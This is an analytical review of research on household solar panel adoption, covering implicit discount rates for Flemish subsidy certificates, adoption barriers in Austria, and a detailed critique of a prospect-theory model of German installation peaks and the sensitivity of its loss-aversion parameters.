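The 15% estimate describes how Flemish households traded present money against future money. It doesn't mean that every buyer needed a 15% return, because the model allows some of them to buy for other reasons, through q and the random tastes.

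Households valued the certificates at far less than the government paid for them. The certificates cost €3.79 billion in present value at the government's 3% borrowing rate. De Groote and Verboven calculate that upfront grants of €1.87 billion would have attracted the same buyers, saving €1.92 billion, or more than €700 for every household in Flanders. Together with the existing tax credit, these grants would at times have covered about 80% of the price of a system. A household that pays so little of the cost has less reason to care whether its roof faces the right way, although it would still have saved on its electricity bill only if the panels worked.

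### Five explanations for the same 15%

A high implicit rate may reflect impatience or anything else that makes future income count for less than money now. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Schleich, Gassmann and colleagues (2016) sort the possible causes into preferences (over time, risk, losses, debt and the environment), predictable behavior that may or may not be rational, and external barriers such as a lack of credit. They argue that the rate alone cannot guide policy, because it does not identify which of these causes is at work.

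The table below illustrates this with the Flemish number. Each household in it will pay €10,000 for a 20-year system only if the system brings in at least €1,598 a year, enough to pay back the price within 6.3 years.

| Explanation | What the household would have to be like |
|---|---|
| Impatience | Discounts future income at 15% |
| Distrust | Discounts at 3%, but expects the income to stop after seven years |
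| Credit limits | Can only raise the money at 15% interest |
| Hidden costs | Discounts at 3%, but counts almost €14,000 of extra trouble and expense |
| Loss aversion | Discounts at 3%, but treats the payment as a loss and the income as a separate gain, with λ = 2.1 |

The last row uses Tversky and Kahneman's curvature of 0.88. A researcher who saw only whether these households bought at a given price and income could not tell them apart.

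Of the five explanations, hidden costs are the least convincing for Flanders. Finding an installer and having people on the roof is a nuisance, but too small a one to outweigh €14,000. And in De Groote and Verboven's model, a nuisance that stays the same from month to month would lower the general appeal q, not the discount factor. Hidden costs are a more serious problem for studies that infer a discount rate only from the fact that people did not buy.

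Distrust of the government is a more plausible explanation. De Groote and Verboven find that the implicit rate comes close to the market rate if they assume that households expected the certificates to end after five years. They note that the government never broke its promise on the certificates, and that doing so would have had legal consequences. But in July 2015 it did introduce a yearly grid fee of €368 for a 4 kW system, so households that had suspected it would reduce their returns in some way were right.

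One of De Groote and Verboven's robustness checks counts against the idea that households distrusted the certificates in particular. It allowed households to discount the certificates and the other benefits, mainly savings on electricity bills, at different rates. The estimated monthly discount factor for the certificates was 0.9933, or a discount rate of about 8% a year. Households appeared to discount the other benefits far more steeply, whereas they should have discounted the certificates more steeply if they had doubted them most. This is only weak evidence, because the estimate for the other benefits is very imprecise.

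The evidence on credit is mixed. Belgian mortgage rates were between 3.6% and 5.3% in these years, and the government subsidized loans for green investments from 2009 to 2011, so many homeowners could have borrowed for much less than 15%. Others could not borrow or did not want to. In Texas, 66% of lessees agreed that tight cash was a key factor in their decision to lease, although their incomes were similar to those of buyers. *Understanding the determinants of rooftop solar installation* (Best, Burke and Nishitateno, 2019) finds that wealthier Australian households are generally more likely to install solar. Credit limits could explain this, but so could wealthier people owning better roofs.

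People with enough cash may still dislike tying it up. The Germans whom Salm and colleagues surveyed wanted an extra 2.76 percentage points of return on a community energy project if they had to leave their money in it for 10 years. That would account for some, but not most, of the gap between 3% and 15%.

The payback rule could produce a high implicit rate. De Groote and Verboven suggest that households may count the benefits up to the payback date, which advertisements often quote, and neglect the rest. The implicit rate again falls close to the market rate if households gave the later benefits less than a fifth of their actual value. On this reading, Flemish households used a rule that leaves out most of what a long-lived system earns, and were not particularly impatient.

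The λ of 2.1 in the table is close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, but this is weak evidence that loss aversion explains the 15% discount rate. The match disappears if households subtract the cost from the income before judging the result as a gain or a loss, and De Groote and Verboven did not test for loss aversion. Even if loss aversion explained all of the 15%, that would not confirm Klein and Deissenroth's model, which applies λ to monthly changes in the return, not to the upfront payment.

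The explanations predict different responses to policy. A low-interest loan should help households that lack cash more than those that doubt the subsidy will last, while a stronger legal guarantee should help the second group more. An upfront grant avoids both problems, so the estimated €1.92 billion saving does not depend much on why households undervalued the certificates. The reason matters more for forecasting, because a rate estimated from Flemish certificates could badly mispredict the response to a loan. Yet *Making the factors underlying the implicit discount rate tangible* (Schleich, Gassmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that leading energy models typically use the same implicit rate for all households in all countries.

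### Households that do not buy even when payback looks good

Atasoy and Madlener (2026), in *Structural and Financial Constraints Driving Residential Solar PV Adoption*, ask why solar adoption remains uneven even though it often looks economically worthwhile. They surveyed 1,001 Austrian households in the winter of 2024–25, oversampling solar owners (36% of the sample), and compared owners with non-owners.

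Households in apartment buildings were 14 to 16 percentage points less likely to have solar panels, after accounting for income, home ownership and other differences. Households in the highest income group were about 14 points more likely to have them than those in the lowest, and households with a heat pump were 34 points more likely. Environmental awareness made no measurable difference. Atasoy and Madlener call these results indicative rather than causal, and note that households may plan solar panels and a heat pump together.

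They also asked non-owners what had stopped them. The shares below combine those who said a reason fully applied with those who said it probably did.

| Reason for not having solar | Share of non-owners |
|---|---|
| Too little capital | 52% |
| Long payback time | 50% |
| Type of building | 48% |
| Real and hidden costs | 47% |
| No interest | 25% |

Atasoy and Madlener conclude that the main obstacle is feasibility rather than willingness. The answers about capital and buildings support this, but the payback answer is harder to classify. Someone who says that 12 years is too long may be able to install panels but has decided that the return is too small or comes too late. Half of non-owners gave this reason, so many of the people who would have to pay for the investment evidently do not find it favorable, even when a researcher does.

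Answers about the building matter when inferring discount rates from low uptake. A patient tenant in an apartment block may have no roof to put solar panels on. If a modeler counts this tenant as a potential buyer and attributes the lack of panels to a high discount rate, the model will wrongly predict that a large enough subsidy would lead the tenant to buy them.

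## The prospect theory model of German solar installations

When Klein and Deissenroth modelled German solar installations using profitability alone, their curve followed the long rise and fall but largely missed the spikes before tariff cuts. To capture the spikes, they made installations depend on both the level of the return and its change. The government usually revealed planned cuts several months ahead, so households could know that the same panels would earn less if connected afterwards. Klein and Deissenroth propose that households feel this difference as a loss and buy early to avoid it, even when the current return is only average.

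### Turning a change in return into a gain or a loss

The model starts from the measure of profitability described earlier, u = e^(20π), where π is the excess return of solar over government bonds. It equals 1 when solar and bonds pay the same. Klein and Deissenroth compare its value this month, u(t), with its value in the months on either side:

forward change = u(t+1) − u(t)

backward change = u(t) − u(t−1)

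The reference point is therefore the offer in an adjacent month. For the forward change, the household judges next month's offer against this month's, and for the backward change it judges this month's offer against last month's. Each change then goes through Tversky and Kahneman's value function v with their original numbers, α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Klein and Deissenroth combine the three pieces into what they call prospect utility:

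U(t) = u(t) − v(forward change) + v(backward change)

installations per month = k · U(t), or zero if U(t) is negative

The constant k is 7,516.2. It converts utility into a number of systems, as c did in the simpler model.

The forward term has a minus sign in front of it. If the return is about to fall, the forward change is a loss with a negative value, so subtracting it raises U and more households buy this month. If the return is about to rise, the forward change is a gain, so subtracting it lowers U and households wait. Klein and Deissenroth reason that the displeasure of missing today's offer is an incentive to build.

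The backward term has a plus sign because it concerns the current offer. After a cut, this month's return looks poor compared with last month's, so the value is negative and lowers U. After an increase, the value is positive and raises U.

### A cut from 3% to 1%

Suppose the excess return has been 3% for some time and a tariff cut then permanently lowers it to 1%. The measure u falls from 1.822 to 1.221, a loss of 0.601. The value of that loss is −2.25 × 0.601^0.88, or −1.437.

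| Month | u | Forward term | Backward term | U | Modelled installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady month at 3% | 1.822 | 0 | 0 | 1.822 | 13,695 |
| Last month before the cut | 1.822 | +1.437 | 0 | 3.259 | 24,495 |
| First month after the cut | 1.221 | 0 | −1.437 | −0.215 | 0 |
| Later months at 1% | 1.221 | 0 | 0 | 1.221 | 9,180 |

Without the gain and loss terms, installations would drop from 13,695 to 9,180. With them, an extra 10,800 households buy in the last month at the old tariff, and nobody buys in the month after.

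An increase in the excess return has a smaller effect. A rise from 1% to 3% is a gain of 0.601, which has a value of only 0.639. About 4,800 fewer households buy in the month before the increase, and 4,800 more in the month after. The 10,800 is 2.25 times the 4,800, and this ratio equals λ.

The forward change in one month is the backward change in the next, so the formula subtracts after a cut whatever it added before, unless that would push installations below zero. In the table, the formula would subtract 10,800 installations in the month after the cut, but there are only 9,180 to remove, so about 1,600 of the added installations remain. This floor at zero seems to have mattered little for Germany as a whole. The constant required to match the recorded total is 7,846 in the profitability model and only 4% lower in the full model.

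Loss aversion in this model therefore has a much larger effect on when households buy than on how many eventually buy. Klein and Deissenroth describe the effect of a stepwise cut as temporary. A grid operator would care about having to connect twice the usual number of systems in one December, but the added terms are of almost no use to a ministry that wants to know how many roofs will have solar in ten years.

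The cancellation also means that gradual changes produce almost no rush. If the government lowers the excess return from 3% to 1% in four monthly steps of half a percentage point, the peak is about 17,300 installations instead of 24,500, and the lowest month has about 6,400 instead of none. In the middle of the decline, the household has just suffered a small loss and is about to suffer another, so the two terms nearly offset each other. This gives some support to the monthly adjustments that Germany adopted in April 2012. Leepa and Unfried also found that the German system temporarily sped up installations, and one of the three alternatives they simulated was a tariff that declines in a straight line.

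The size of the rush also depends on how profitable solar was before the cut. A cut from 1% to −1% is again two percentage points but adds only 7,600 installations to the last month, because u is exponential and falls by less when it starts from a lower level.

### How closely the model follows the record

Adding the gain and loss terms raises the model's correlation with monthly installations from 0.62 to 0.85. The share of variation explained by a linear fit rises from 38% to 72%. Klein and Deissenroth report that the model almost always gets the timing of the peaks right but gets some of their heights wrong.

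The constant k does not affect the correlation of 0.85, because multiplying every monthly value by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. Klein and Deissenroth therefore reached 0.85 without fitting any number to the German data, which is impressive. But they knew about the peaks when they chose the equation, so this is an in-sample fit.

Matching the dates of the peaks is also a fairly easy test. Klein and Deissenroth estimated monthly system prices by drawing straight lines between quarterly figures, so prices in the model change smoothly and most of the abrupt changes in the return come from the tariff. Any formula that rewards buying before the return drops will then have a peak in the last month of the old tariff, whether or not it uses prospect theory. The heights of the peaks are a better test of the value function, because they depend on how much weight a loss of a given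 size gets, and the model matches them less well.

The correlation also does not measure how far off the monthly numbers are. If every modelled peak and trough were twice as far from the average, the correlation would still be 0.85. A utility planning its grid connections would want to know the typical error in systems per month, which Klein and Deissenroth do not report. The formula also gives a month with no installations after a large cut. That is hard to believe in a country of Germany's size, because some installers will miss the deadline and some owners will still find the new tariff good enough.

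### The missing peak of 2011

The model misses one peak entirely, in mid-2011. Klein and Deissenroth point out that it coincided with the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, which began that March, and with a shift in German opinion toward renewable energy. They interpret k as the general willingness to buy at a given return, so a change in attitudes could have raised k temporarily.

The timing is compatible with this explanation but does not strongly support it. According to EuPD Research's *German photovoltaics market* (2011), a market researcher's commentary on the official figures, Germany installed only about 700 megawatts (MW) of solar from March through May. pv magazine's *Germany* (2011) gives preliminary figures of 664 MW for June alone, about 800 MW for July and about 450 MW for August. These totals include solar farms and commercial roofs, so they help date the surge but do not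 measure it among households. A family that decided to buy in March might well have had to wait until June for an installer. But a lasting change in attitudes should also have raised installations in later years, whereas a single value of k fits most of the record before and after 2011.

Another possible explanation is a proposed tariff cut that never took effect. The Federal Environment Ministry's *Environment Minister Röttgen* (2011) describes a joint proposal by the minister and the solar industry in January 2011 to bring part of the next cut forward to July 1. The early cut could be as large as 15%, depending on how much solar Germany installed from March to May. Officials would extrapolate those three months to a full year and make no early cut if the result was 3,500 MW or less. The 700 MW installed in those months amounted to only 2,800 MW a year, and on June 16 pv magazine (2011)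 reported that there would be no July cut.

So for most of the spring, households had some reason to connect their panels before July. Klein and Deissenroth's model leaves this out because it uses solar's actual return in the following month as households' expected return. The tariff did not change in July, so households in the model had no upcoming cut to avoid in June.

One could extend the formula to cover such a threat. Suppose the excess return in June was 3% and households thought there was a 50% chance of a cut to 1%. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights for losses, a 50% chance counts as about 45%. The formula then gives about 18,600 installations in June, compared with 13,700 if nobody expects a cut. It gives no slump in July, because the return did not fall.

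The threatened cut cannot fully explain the summer peak, since July was even stronger than June. EuPD Research reported that customers had been putting off installations from month to month in the hope of lower prices, and it expected the market to speed up after the announcement that the tariff would hold. Some of the peak may have been this delayed demand. The prospect theory model has trouble explaining such waiting, because when prices fall steadily, the gain a household expects next month and the gain it has just received nearly cancel. A researcher would need monthly counts of small systems and some record of what households expected at the time to separate these explanations.

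The episode does support one of Klein and Deissenroth's policy conclusions, that temporary rushes become a problem mainly when the government bases the next tariff on installations over a short period. In 2011 that period was three months. Germany installed about 1,900 MW from June to August, an annual rate of more than 7,600 MW. If officials had used those months instead, the annual rate would have passed the 7,500 MW threshold for the largest cut.

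### What the model achieves with few assumptions

Klein and Deissenroth find it remarkable that parameter values from laboratory gambles work for rooftop solar without adjustment. A high correlation would have been much less surprising if they had chosen α and λ to match the German peaks. They call the approach "fundamental" because its parts come from compound interest and behavioral experiments, and only k comes from the installation record.

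The model also needs little data. Its main inputs are tariffs, electricity prices, system prices, bond yields, a national count of installations and assumptions about the range of German roofs. By contrast, *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026) required the location, property characteristics and electricity use of individual homes in Austin, Texas. Few governments could assemble such records for a whole country. Klein and Deissenroth wanted a formula that researchers could build into models of an entire energy system, where simulating neighborhoods in detail would be impractical.

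Klein and Deissenroth also compare their model with earlier attempts to link German returns to installations. Grau (2014), in *Responsive feed-in tariff adjustment to dynamic technology development*, simulates weekly installations of systems up to 30 kW from their profitability and the time a project takes, and reports that the simulation accurately replicates the market. In the simulation, the delay between decision and installation shrinks when a tariff cut is coming. Klein and Deissenroth object that researchers have to recalibrate Grau's model as adoption behavior changes, whereas their own k stays the same for nine years. But Grau's result shows that a model can reproduce German installations without prospect theory.

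In principle, the method should work for other kinds of support, because calculating returns requires only cash flows, whether they come from a tariff, a tax credit or a purchase agreement. But Klein and Deissenroth limit it to investments with low running costs and short installation times. A wind farm takes years to plan, so the month it starts operating is a poor guide to when someone decided to build it.

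### Choices hidden in the formula

The model does use the laboratory parameters unchanged, but this is less restrictive than it sounds, because the predictions also depend on the scale of u, which no experiment determines. Tversky and Kahneman's students judged gains and losses in dollars, whereas those in the German model are changes in u, which Klein and Deissenroth scaled to equal 1 when solar and bonds pay the same. If they had scaled it to equal 100 and made k 100 times smaller to compensate, the gain and loss terms would have counted for only 58% as much relative to u, because the exponent of 0.88 shrinks large numbers proportionally more than small ones. The peak in the example would then have been about 19,900 instead of 24,500.

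The formula also adds the level of u and the value of its changes with equal weight. A household might care far more about whether solar is a good investment than about whether it was a slightly better one last month. The laboratory value of λ does not determine the relative weight of these two terms, because λ only measures how heavily losses count compared with gains.

The length of the time step matters even more. Klein and Deissenroth use one month because their data are monthly and Germany has adjusted tariffs monthly since 2012. If households instead compared today's offer with the one three months away, the example would have 24,500 installations in each of the three months before the cut and none in the three months after it. The rush would be three times as large with the same α, λ and k. The model therefore has only one fitted constant, but someone had to choose several of its other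 numbers.

The laboratory values may also not apply to money spread over time. In *Intertemporal Prospect Theory*, Lampe and Weber (2021) asked a representative sample to choose between lotteries and safe payments, with payouts immediately, after three months and after six months. The value functions they estimated were almost straight lines, and λ was close to 1. Setting both α and λ to 1 in the example gives about 18,200 installations in the last month before the cut, which is still a peak but a much smaller one. Six months is much shorter than the 20 years of a feed-in tariff, so the study does not establish the right values for solar, but it does weaken the case for using a λ of 2.25 by default.

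### What the model leaves out

Lampe and Weber found that people distorted probabilities in much the same way as in experiments with immediate payouts. Klein and Deissenroth left this part of prospect theory, called probability weighting, out of their model to keep it simple. Lampe and Weber note that most studies of decisions over time also leave it out, though they include loss aversion. The omission does little harm when a tariff cut is already law, but when a cut is still under negotiation, as the one proposed for July 2011 was, how likely households think the cut is may matter more than anything else.

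Using next month's actual return as the expected return also gives households knowledge they could not have had. They might know the next tariff, but not next month's bond yield or the price an installer would quote. The model also makes households unusually shortsighted, since they look only one month ahead. In the model, a family that learns in September of a tariff cut in January has no additional reason to buy until December. In practice, it would probably sign a contract much earlier for fear that installers would be fully booked.

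In the model, the number of households that could still buy never shrinks either. If the excess return stays at 3%, the model gives 13,695 installations every month forever, regardless of how many roofs already have panels. Klein and Deissenroth attribute the slump after a cut to disappointment with the new offer, but the most interested households have also just bought. The backward term may reflect a shortage of ready buyers, which would have little to do with how people feel about losses.

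The model omits peer effects, the influence of neighbors' panels on a household's decision. Klein and Deissenroth say that they could not estimate this influence from their data, and that their results do not allow conclusions about personal values or attitudes. They argue that better returns should push every group, including committed environmentalists, in the same direction. This argument seems reasonable for the direction of the response, but not for its size. If each new system persuades a neighbor, the same tariff will attract more buyers in 2012 than in 2006, and a constant k cannot reflect this.

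Souyris and colleagues classify the German model as forward-looking but not structural. A structural model estimates households' underlying preferences, which should stay the same when the policy changes, so researchers can use it to simulate untried policies. Other models may rest on patterns that held only under the old policy. Klein and Deissenroth would presumably object that λ and compound interest don't depend on German law. But in their model k alone converts utility into purchases, and they acknowledge that k could change if attitudes to solar changed. A new type of subsidy might change it too, for instance by bringing in households that could not previously afford panels. Souyris and colleagues test their own model against several rivals, but not against the German one.

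Klein and Deissenroth acknowledge that the option value of waiting, a rational alternative to loss aversion, might also explain the peaks, and they suggest that later studies compare the two. They also recommend trying the method in other countries and on institutional investors, because they want a second case before making any forecast.

### Later uses

No one appears to have tested the formula directly in a second country. EconPapers, an index of economics research, counted 30 citations of Klein and Deissenroth by March 2025. Judging by their titles, none of the citing works listed on a related index is such a test. Several are about rooftop solar in places such as Queensland, Flanders and Thailand, while others use prospect theory for different purposes, such as ranking power sources or choosing a plan for a small local grid.

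*Sociodynamic modeling of small-scale PV adoption and insights on future expansion* (Candas, Siala and Hamacher, 2019) comes closest to testing the model in a second country, but it uses a different theory, which combines the economics of household solar with public approval and trust. According to Souyris and colleagues, it covers Germany and Italy and examines the effects of profitability, public opinion and households' use of their own power. It could have shown whether the prospect theory formula also reproduces the Italian peaks, but it studied how opinion spreads.

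Other researchers have applied prospect theory where uncertainty is greater. Tao, Moncada and Delarue (2023), in *Exploring the impact of boundedly rational power plant investment decision-making*, use it to model companies that invest in power plants and find that the behavior it describes makes the electricity system more expensive and its future more uncertain. They highlight reference dependence. *A Decision-Making Framework for New Member Integration in Renewable Energy Communities* (2026) applies the theory to groups of households that share renewable power and do not know what grid electricity will cost over the coming years. It uses prospect theory only for these long-term decisions and assumes that daily operation is rational, since a computer can handle it. Both studies support using prospect theory in energy models, but neither tests whether it predicts monthly solar purchases.

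Klein and Deissenroth described their model as one of the first numerical applications of prospect theory in energy research. *The behavioural aspect of green technology investments* (2016) had already adopted Tversky and Kahneman's value function for green investments, with the status quo as the reference point, though for decision-makers inside organizations rather than households.

The same researchers later took a broader approach. In *Modelling Complex Investment Decisions for Renewables with Machine Learning*, Frey and Klein (2018) combined records of 1.4 million German solar investments from 1991 to 2014 with data on employment, elections and whether an area was urban or rural. They wrote that the factors behind private investment were "still somewhat unknown." Frey, Klein and Deissenroth (2019) continued this work with several machine learning methods in *Modelling complex investment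 decisions in Germany for Renewables*.

The hope that models of the whole energy system would use the formula has also not been met in at least one obvious case. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which funded the 2017 study, has an electricity market model called AMIRIS. According to DLR's *InvestAgent project results*, researchers extended it to simulate companies' investments in wind, solar and batteries, but not yet households' investments in solar. Users still have to enter the amount of rooftop capacity themselves.

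## How to check the fitted parameters for sensitivity

Anyone using the German formula in another country, or in a model of a whole energy system, has to decide which of its parameter values to keep. Klein and Deissenroth fitted only k. The table shows where they got the others and which values they tested.

| Number | Value | Origin | Values they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, α | 0.88 | Borrowed | 0.3 to 1.0 |
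| Loss aversion, λ | 2.25 | Borrowed | 0.5 to 4.0 |
| Response to returns, κ | 20 | Assumed | 10 to 30 |
| Time step | One month | Assumed | None |
| Weight on each change term | 1 | Assumed | None |
| Value of u when solar and bonds pay the same | 1 | Assumed | None |
| Scaling constant, k | 7,516 | Fitted | None |

A sensitivity analysis changes numbers like these and records how far the results move. If they barely move, a rough guess is good enough.

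Klein and Deissenroth estimated profitability by averaging over 100,000 simulated systems. Other researchers often use similar simulations to measure risk, but this average is not a sensitivity analysis, because averaging does not correct an assumption that is wrong for every roof. For example, their formula makes a 5 kWp system about 4% more expensive per kilowatt than a 10 kWp one, based on American prices from 2011. If that gap was different in Germany, simulating more systems would not correct it.

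### Changing one number at a time

Klein and Deissenroth reran the model with different values of α, λ and κ, changing one parameter at a time and keeping the others at their usual values. They plotted each run against the recorded data but did not report the correlation, so readers have to judge the fit by eye.

Higher values of κ move more of the modelled installations into the profitable years between 2009 and 2012. With κ = 10, a steady month with an excess return of 3% has 22% more installations than one with 1%. With κ = 20 the difference is 49%, and with κ = 30 it is 82%.

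Higher values of λ make the peaks taller and the troughs deeper but leave them in the same months. Klein and Deissenroth call the model "rather robust" to λ, but this holds only for the timing. In the earlier example, a tariff cut lowers the excess return from 3% to 1%. Raising λ from 0.5 to 4 with k unchanged increases installations in the last month before the cut from 16,100 to 32,900, a difference that would matter to a grid operator.

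The curvature α matters most when it is low, and Klein and Deissenroth report that the model fits the record poorly when α is below 0.5. The table shows why by comparing the extra installations in the last month before a large fall in the excess return from 3% with those before a tiny fall.

| α | Fall of 2 points | Fall of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10,200 | 610 |
| 0.88 | 10,800 | 910 |
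| 0.5 | 13,100 | 3,200 |
| 0.3 | 14,500 | 6,200 |

Lowering the exponent on a number between 0 and 1 makes the result larger, and the smallest numbers grow the most in proportion. With α = 0.3, a fall of 0.1 percentage points produces more than 40% of the rush that a fall of 2 percentage points does. Bond yields can easily move by 0.1 percentage points in a month, so the modelled curve shows many spikes that never happened.

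### Peaks without loss aversion

The model peaks in the same months even with λ = 0.5, where a gain weighs twice as much as a loss, the opposite of loss aversion. This robustness is reassuring when the right value of λ is unknown, but it also means that the dates of the German peaks are almost no evidence for λ = 2.25, or for loss aversion at all.

Setting both α and λ to 1 removes loss aversion and curvature. The value function then returns each change as it is, and the formula becomes

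U(t) = u(t) − [u(t+1) − u(t)] + [u(t) − u(t−1)]

U(t) = 3u(t) − u(t+1) − u(t−1)

If u is constant or changes linearly, the two neighboring months average to u(t), so the formula gives u(t). It gives a different result only where the slope of u changes. In the month before a sudden cut, it gives 3 × 1.822 − 1.221 − 1.822 = 2.423, or about 18,200 installations. In the month after, it gives 3 × 1.221 − 1.221 − 1.822 = 0.621, or about 4,700. The steady levels are 13,700 before the cut and 9,200 after it, so installations peak just before the cut and slump just after. This pattern requires only that households compare each month's offer with those of the months before and after.

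With the laboratory values, the peak is 24,500, so any evidence for loss aversion has to come from the heights of the peaks.

Even the heights cannot settle the matter, because λ is mixed up with the weight on the change terms. Klein and Deissenroth set this weight to 1 without discussing alternatives. If we call it ω, the formula is

U(t) = u(t) − ω · v(forward change) + ω · v(backward change)

When the change is a loss, ω and λ appear only as a product. A model with λ = 2.25 and ω = 1 therefore treats every loss exactly as a model with λ = 1 and ω = 2.25 does. In the second model, people care a lot about changes in either direction.

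| Modelled installations | λ = 2.25, ω = 1 | λ = 1, ω = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Month before a cut from 3% to 1% | 24,500 | 24,500 |
| Month after the cut | 0 | 0 |
| Month before a rise from 1% to 3% | 4,400 | 0 |
| Month after the rise | 18,500 | 24,500 |

We would need sudden rises in the return to distinguish the two models. The German record from 2006 to 2014 has few, since most of its abrupt changes were tariff cuts. Returns rose when panels got cheaper, but too gradually to have much effect in either model. Germany raised its tariffs in 2022, which might have made a good test, but electricity prices also rose sharply that year.

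Laboratory researchers have a similar problem. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, point out that λ has no effect on a choice between two gains-only gambles. It also cannot change which of two loss-only gambles is better, because it multiplies the value of both. Experimenters can estimate λ much more easily if they include gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss.

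### The units of gains and losses

Harrison and Swarthout also explain that λ has a clear meaning only if the value function has the same exponent for gains and losses. Suppose the exponent is 0.9 for gains and 0.8 for losses, and λ is 2 when we measure money in euros. For the same preferences, λ is 3.2 in cents. Klein and Deissenroth avoid this problem because they use 0.88 for both gains and losses.

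They do have the scaling problem described earlier, in which the relative weight of the change terms depends on the units of u. Multiplying u by a factor s has the same effect as changing that weight from ω to ω · s^(α−1). With α = 0.88, making u 100 times larger reduces the weight to 58% of ω. With α = 0.5, the weight would fall to 10% of ω, and with α = 1 it would not change.

This complicates the test of α. When Klein and Deissenroth lowered α, they made households react more to small changes relative to large ones, but they also made them react more to changes in general. To separate these effects, a modeler could pick a reference change x₀, such as the change in u from a typical tariff cut, and write the value function as

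v(x) = x₀ · (x / x₀)^α for gains

v(x) = −λ · x₀ · (−x / x₀)^α for losses

A loss of size x₀ then has a value of −λx₀ whatever α is. The scale of u no longer matters either, because x₀ scales with it. If x₀ is the two-point cut in the example, that cut adds 10,200 installations at every value of α. With α = 0.3, a fall of 0.1 points adds 4,400, compared with 6,200 in the original version and 610 when α is 1. So most of the exaggeration comes from the curvature, and Klein and Deissenroth's conclusion about low values of α probably still holds.

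### Measured values of λ since 1992

Since Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 25 students, researchers have measured λ hundreds of times. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.82 and 2.10. The individual estimates vary more widely. In the 2021 version of the paper, the median estimate is 1.69, and about 6% of the estimates show no loss aversion.

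A smaller meta-analysis from 2018, by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, gives a much lower average loss aversion of 1.31. They took published experiments with gambles that mixed gains and losses, kept those whose original data they could get, and fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them. This gave 19 estimates from 17 articles. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, report that only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion. They attribute the gap between the two meta-analyses to differences in the studies, the tasks and the versions of the model.

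It isn't obvious which of these averages best suits solar. The larger meta-analysis covers far more evidence, but it leaves out studies that compare what people would pay for an item with what they would accept to give it up, because most of those researchers had not set out to estimate λ. Those studies concern choices without risk, and Klein and Deissenroth treat a solar purchase as such a choice. Brown and colleagues also describe a 2014 meta-analysis by Neumann and Böckenholt of how consumers choose between brands. It covers 109 estimates from 33 studies and gives an average λ of 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies. Choosing a brand is a purchase, like buying solar panels, but it is a cheap one that people make often.

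*Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches* (Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee, 2025) gives a fourth estimate, based on a reanalysis of more than 140,000 choices by 686 people. The estimated overall average for loss aversion is about 1.54, with a plausible range from 1.12 to 1.96.

The next table shows how much each value would change the rush before the two-point cut, with α = 0.88 and ω = 1.

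| Source of λ | λ | Extra installations in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 10,800 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | 9,400 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, adjusted | 1.73 | 8,300 |
| Abburu and colleagues | 1.54 | 7,400 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | 6,300 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | 4,800 |

Replacing the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 with 1.955 reduces the predicted rush by 13%. This is a small change for a model that sometimes gets the height of peaks wrong, but using the lowest average would reduce the rush by 42%.

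The measured λ also depends on how researchers ask the question. Many experiments offer a fixed gain and a list of possible losses, most of them smaller than the gain. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of a 50-50 bet to win $100 or lose $10, $25, $50 or $100. Someone who answered at random would have an average λ of 3.47, because nearly every possible answer implies loss aversion. In their own experiments, the average λ for small stakes was 1.46 with the original lists. It was 0.92 when the losses extended as far above the gain as below it and appeared in random order. With similarly balanced lists, the average was 1.16 for losses around $40 and 1.54 for losses around $100.

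If λ keeps rising with the stakes, its value for a €10,000 solar system could be well above 1.54, but very few experimenters can afford to test stakes that large. The choices in these experiments were also hypothetical.

*Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced* argues that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. It cites a 2015 study in which Walasek and Stewart made loss aversion disappear, or even reverse, by changing the 50-50 gambles that people saw. On this view, a person's λ depends partly on the other gambles in the experiment. If the same is true of solar, a household that has seen tariffs fall by 15% at a time may barely react to a cut of 1%, and no fixed λ would describe that household.

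The borrowed α is also uncertain. When Abburu and colleagues estimated α along with λ, the median was 0.50 with one statistical method and 0.42 with another. The German model fits poorly below 0.5, so replacing the 1992 curvature with these newer values could well give a poor fit. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, combines 812 estimates from 166 papers and finds that the average pattern agrees with prospect theory, including its curvature. But *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, another version of the study, reports vast differences between studies and finds that people's answers depend systematically on the procedure used.

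### One λ for a whole country

Loss aversion also varies between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, ran three surveys with real payments on a representative sample of 3,000 people in the US. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that would lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70–90% of people were loss averse.

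In the German formula, the size of the rush before a cut is proportional to λ, so a mixed population produces the same rush as one in which every household has the average λ. If half of all households have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 3.5, applying the formula to each half separately gives about 23,300 installations in the last month before the two-point cut, exactly as it does when every household has λ = 2.

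In the month after the cut, however, the formula gives no installations if everyone has λ = 2, while in the mixed population the loss-tolerant half still buys about 3,400 systems. Letting λ vary among households could therefore remove the implausible result of no installations. That would require estimating how λ varies among homeowners, who may not resemble the whole population.

### From lotteries to roofs

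Even if λ is measured perfectly in gambles, the value might be wrong for a solar purchase. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) provides the best test of how well prospect theory carries over to new situations, though only from some gambles to others. It uses data on 44 groups of people from 14 papers. Each person stated the certain amount they valued as much as a gamble with two possible outcomes. The study fits several models to one group at a time and uses them to predict another group's answers.

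When the training and test data came from the same group, two machine learning methods beat both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small, with prospect theory's error on average 6% larger than that of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When the test data came from a different group, the upper limit of the likely error was about twice as high for the machine learning methods as for the economic models.

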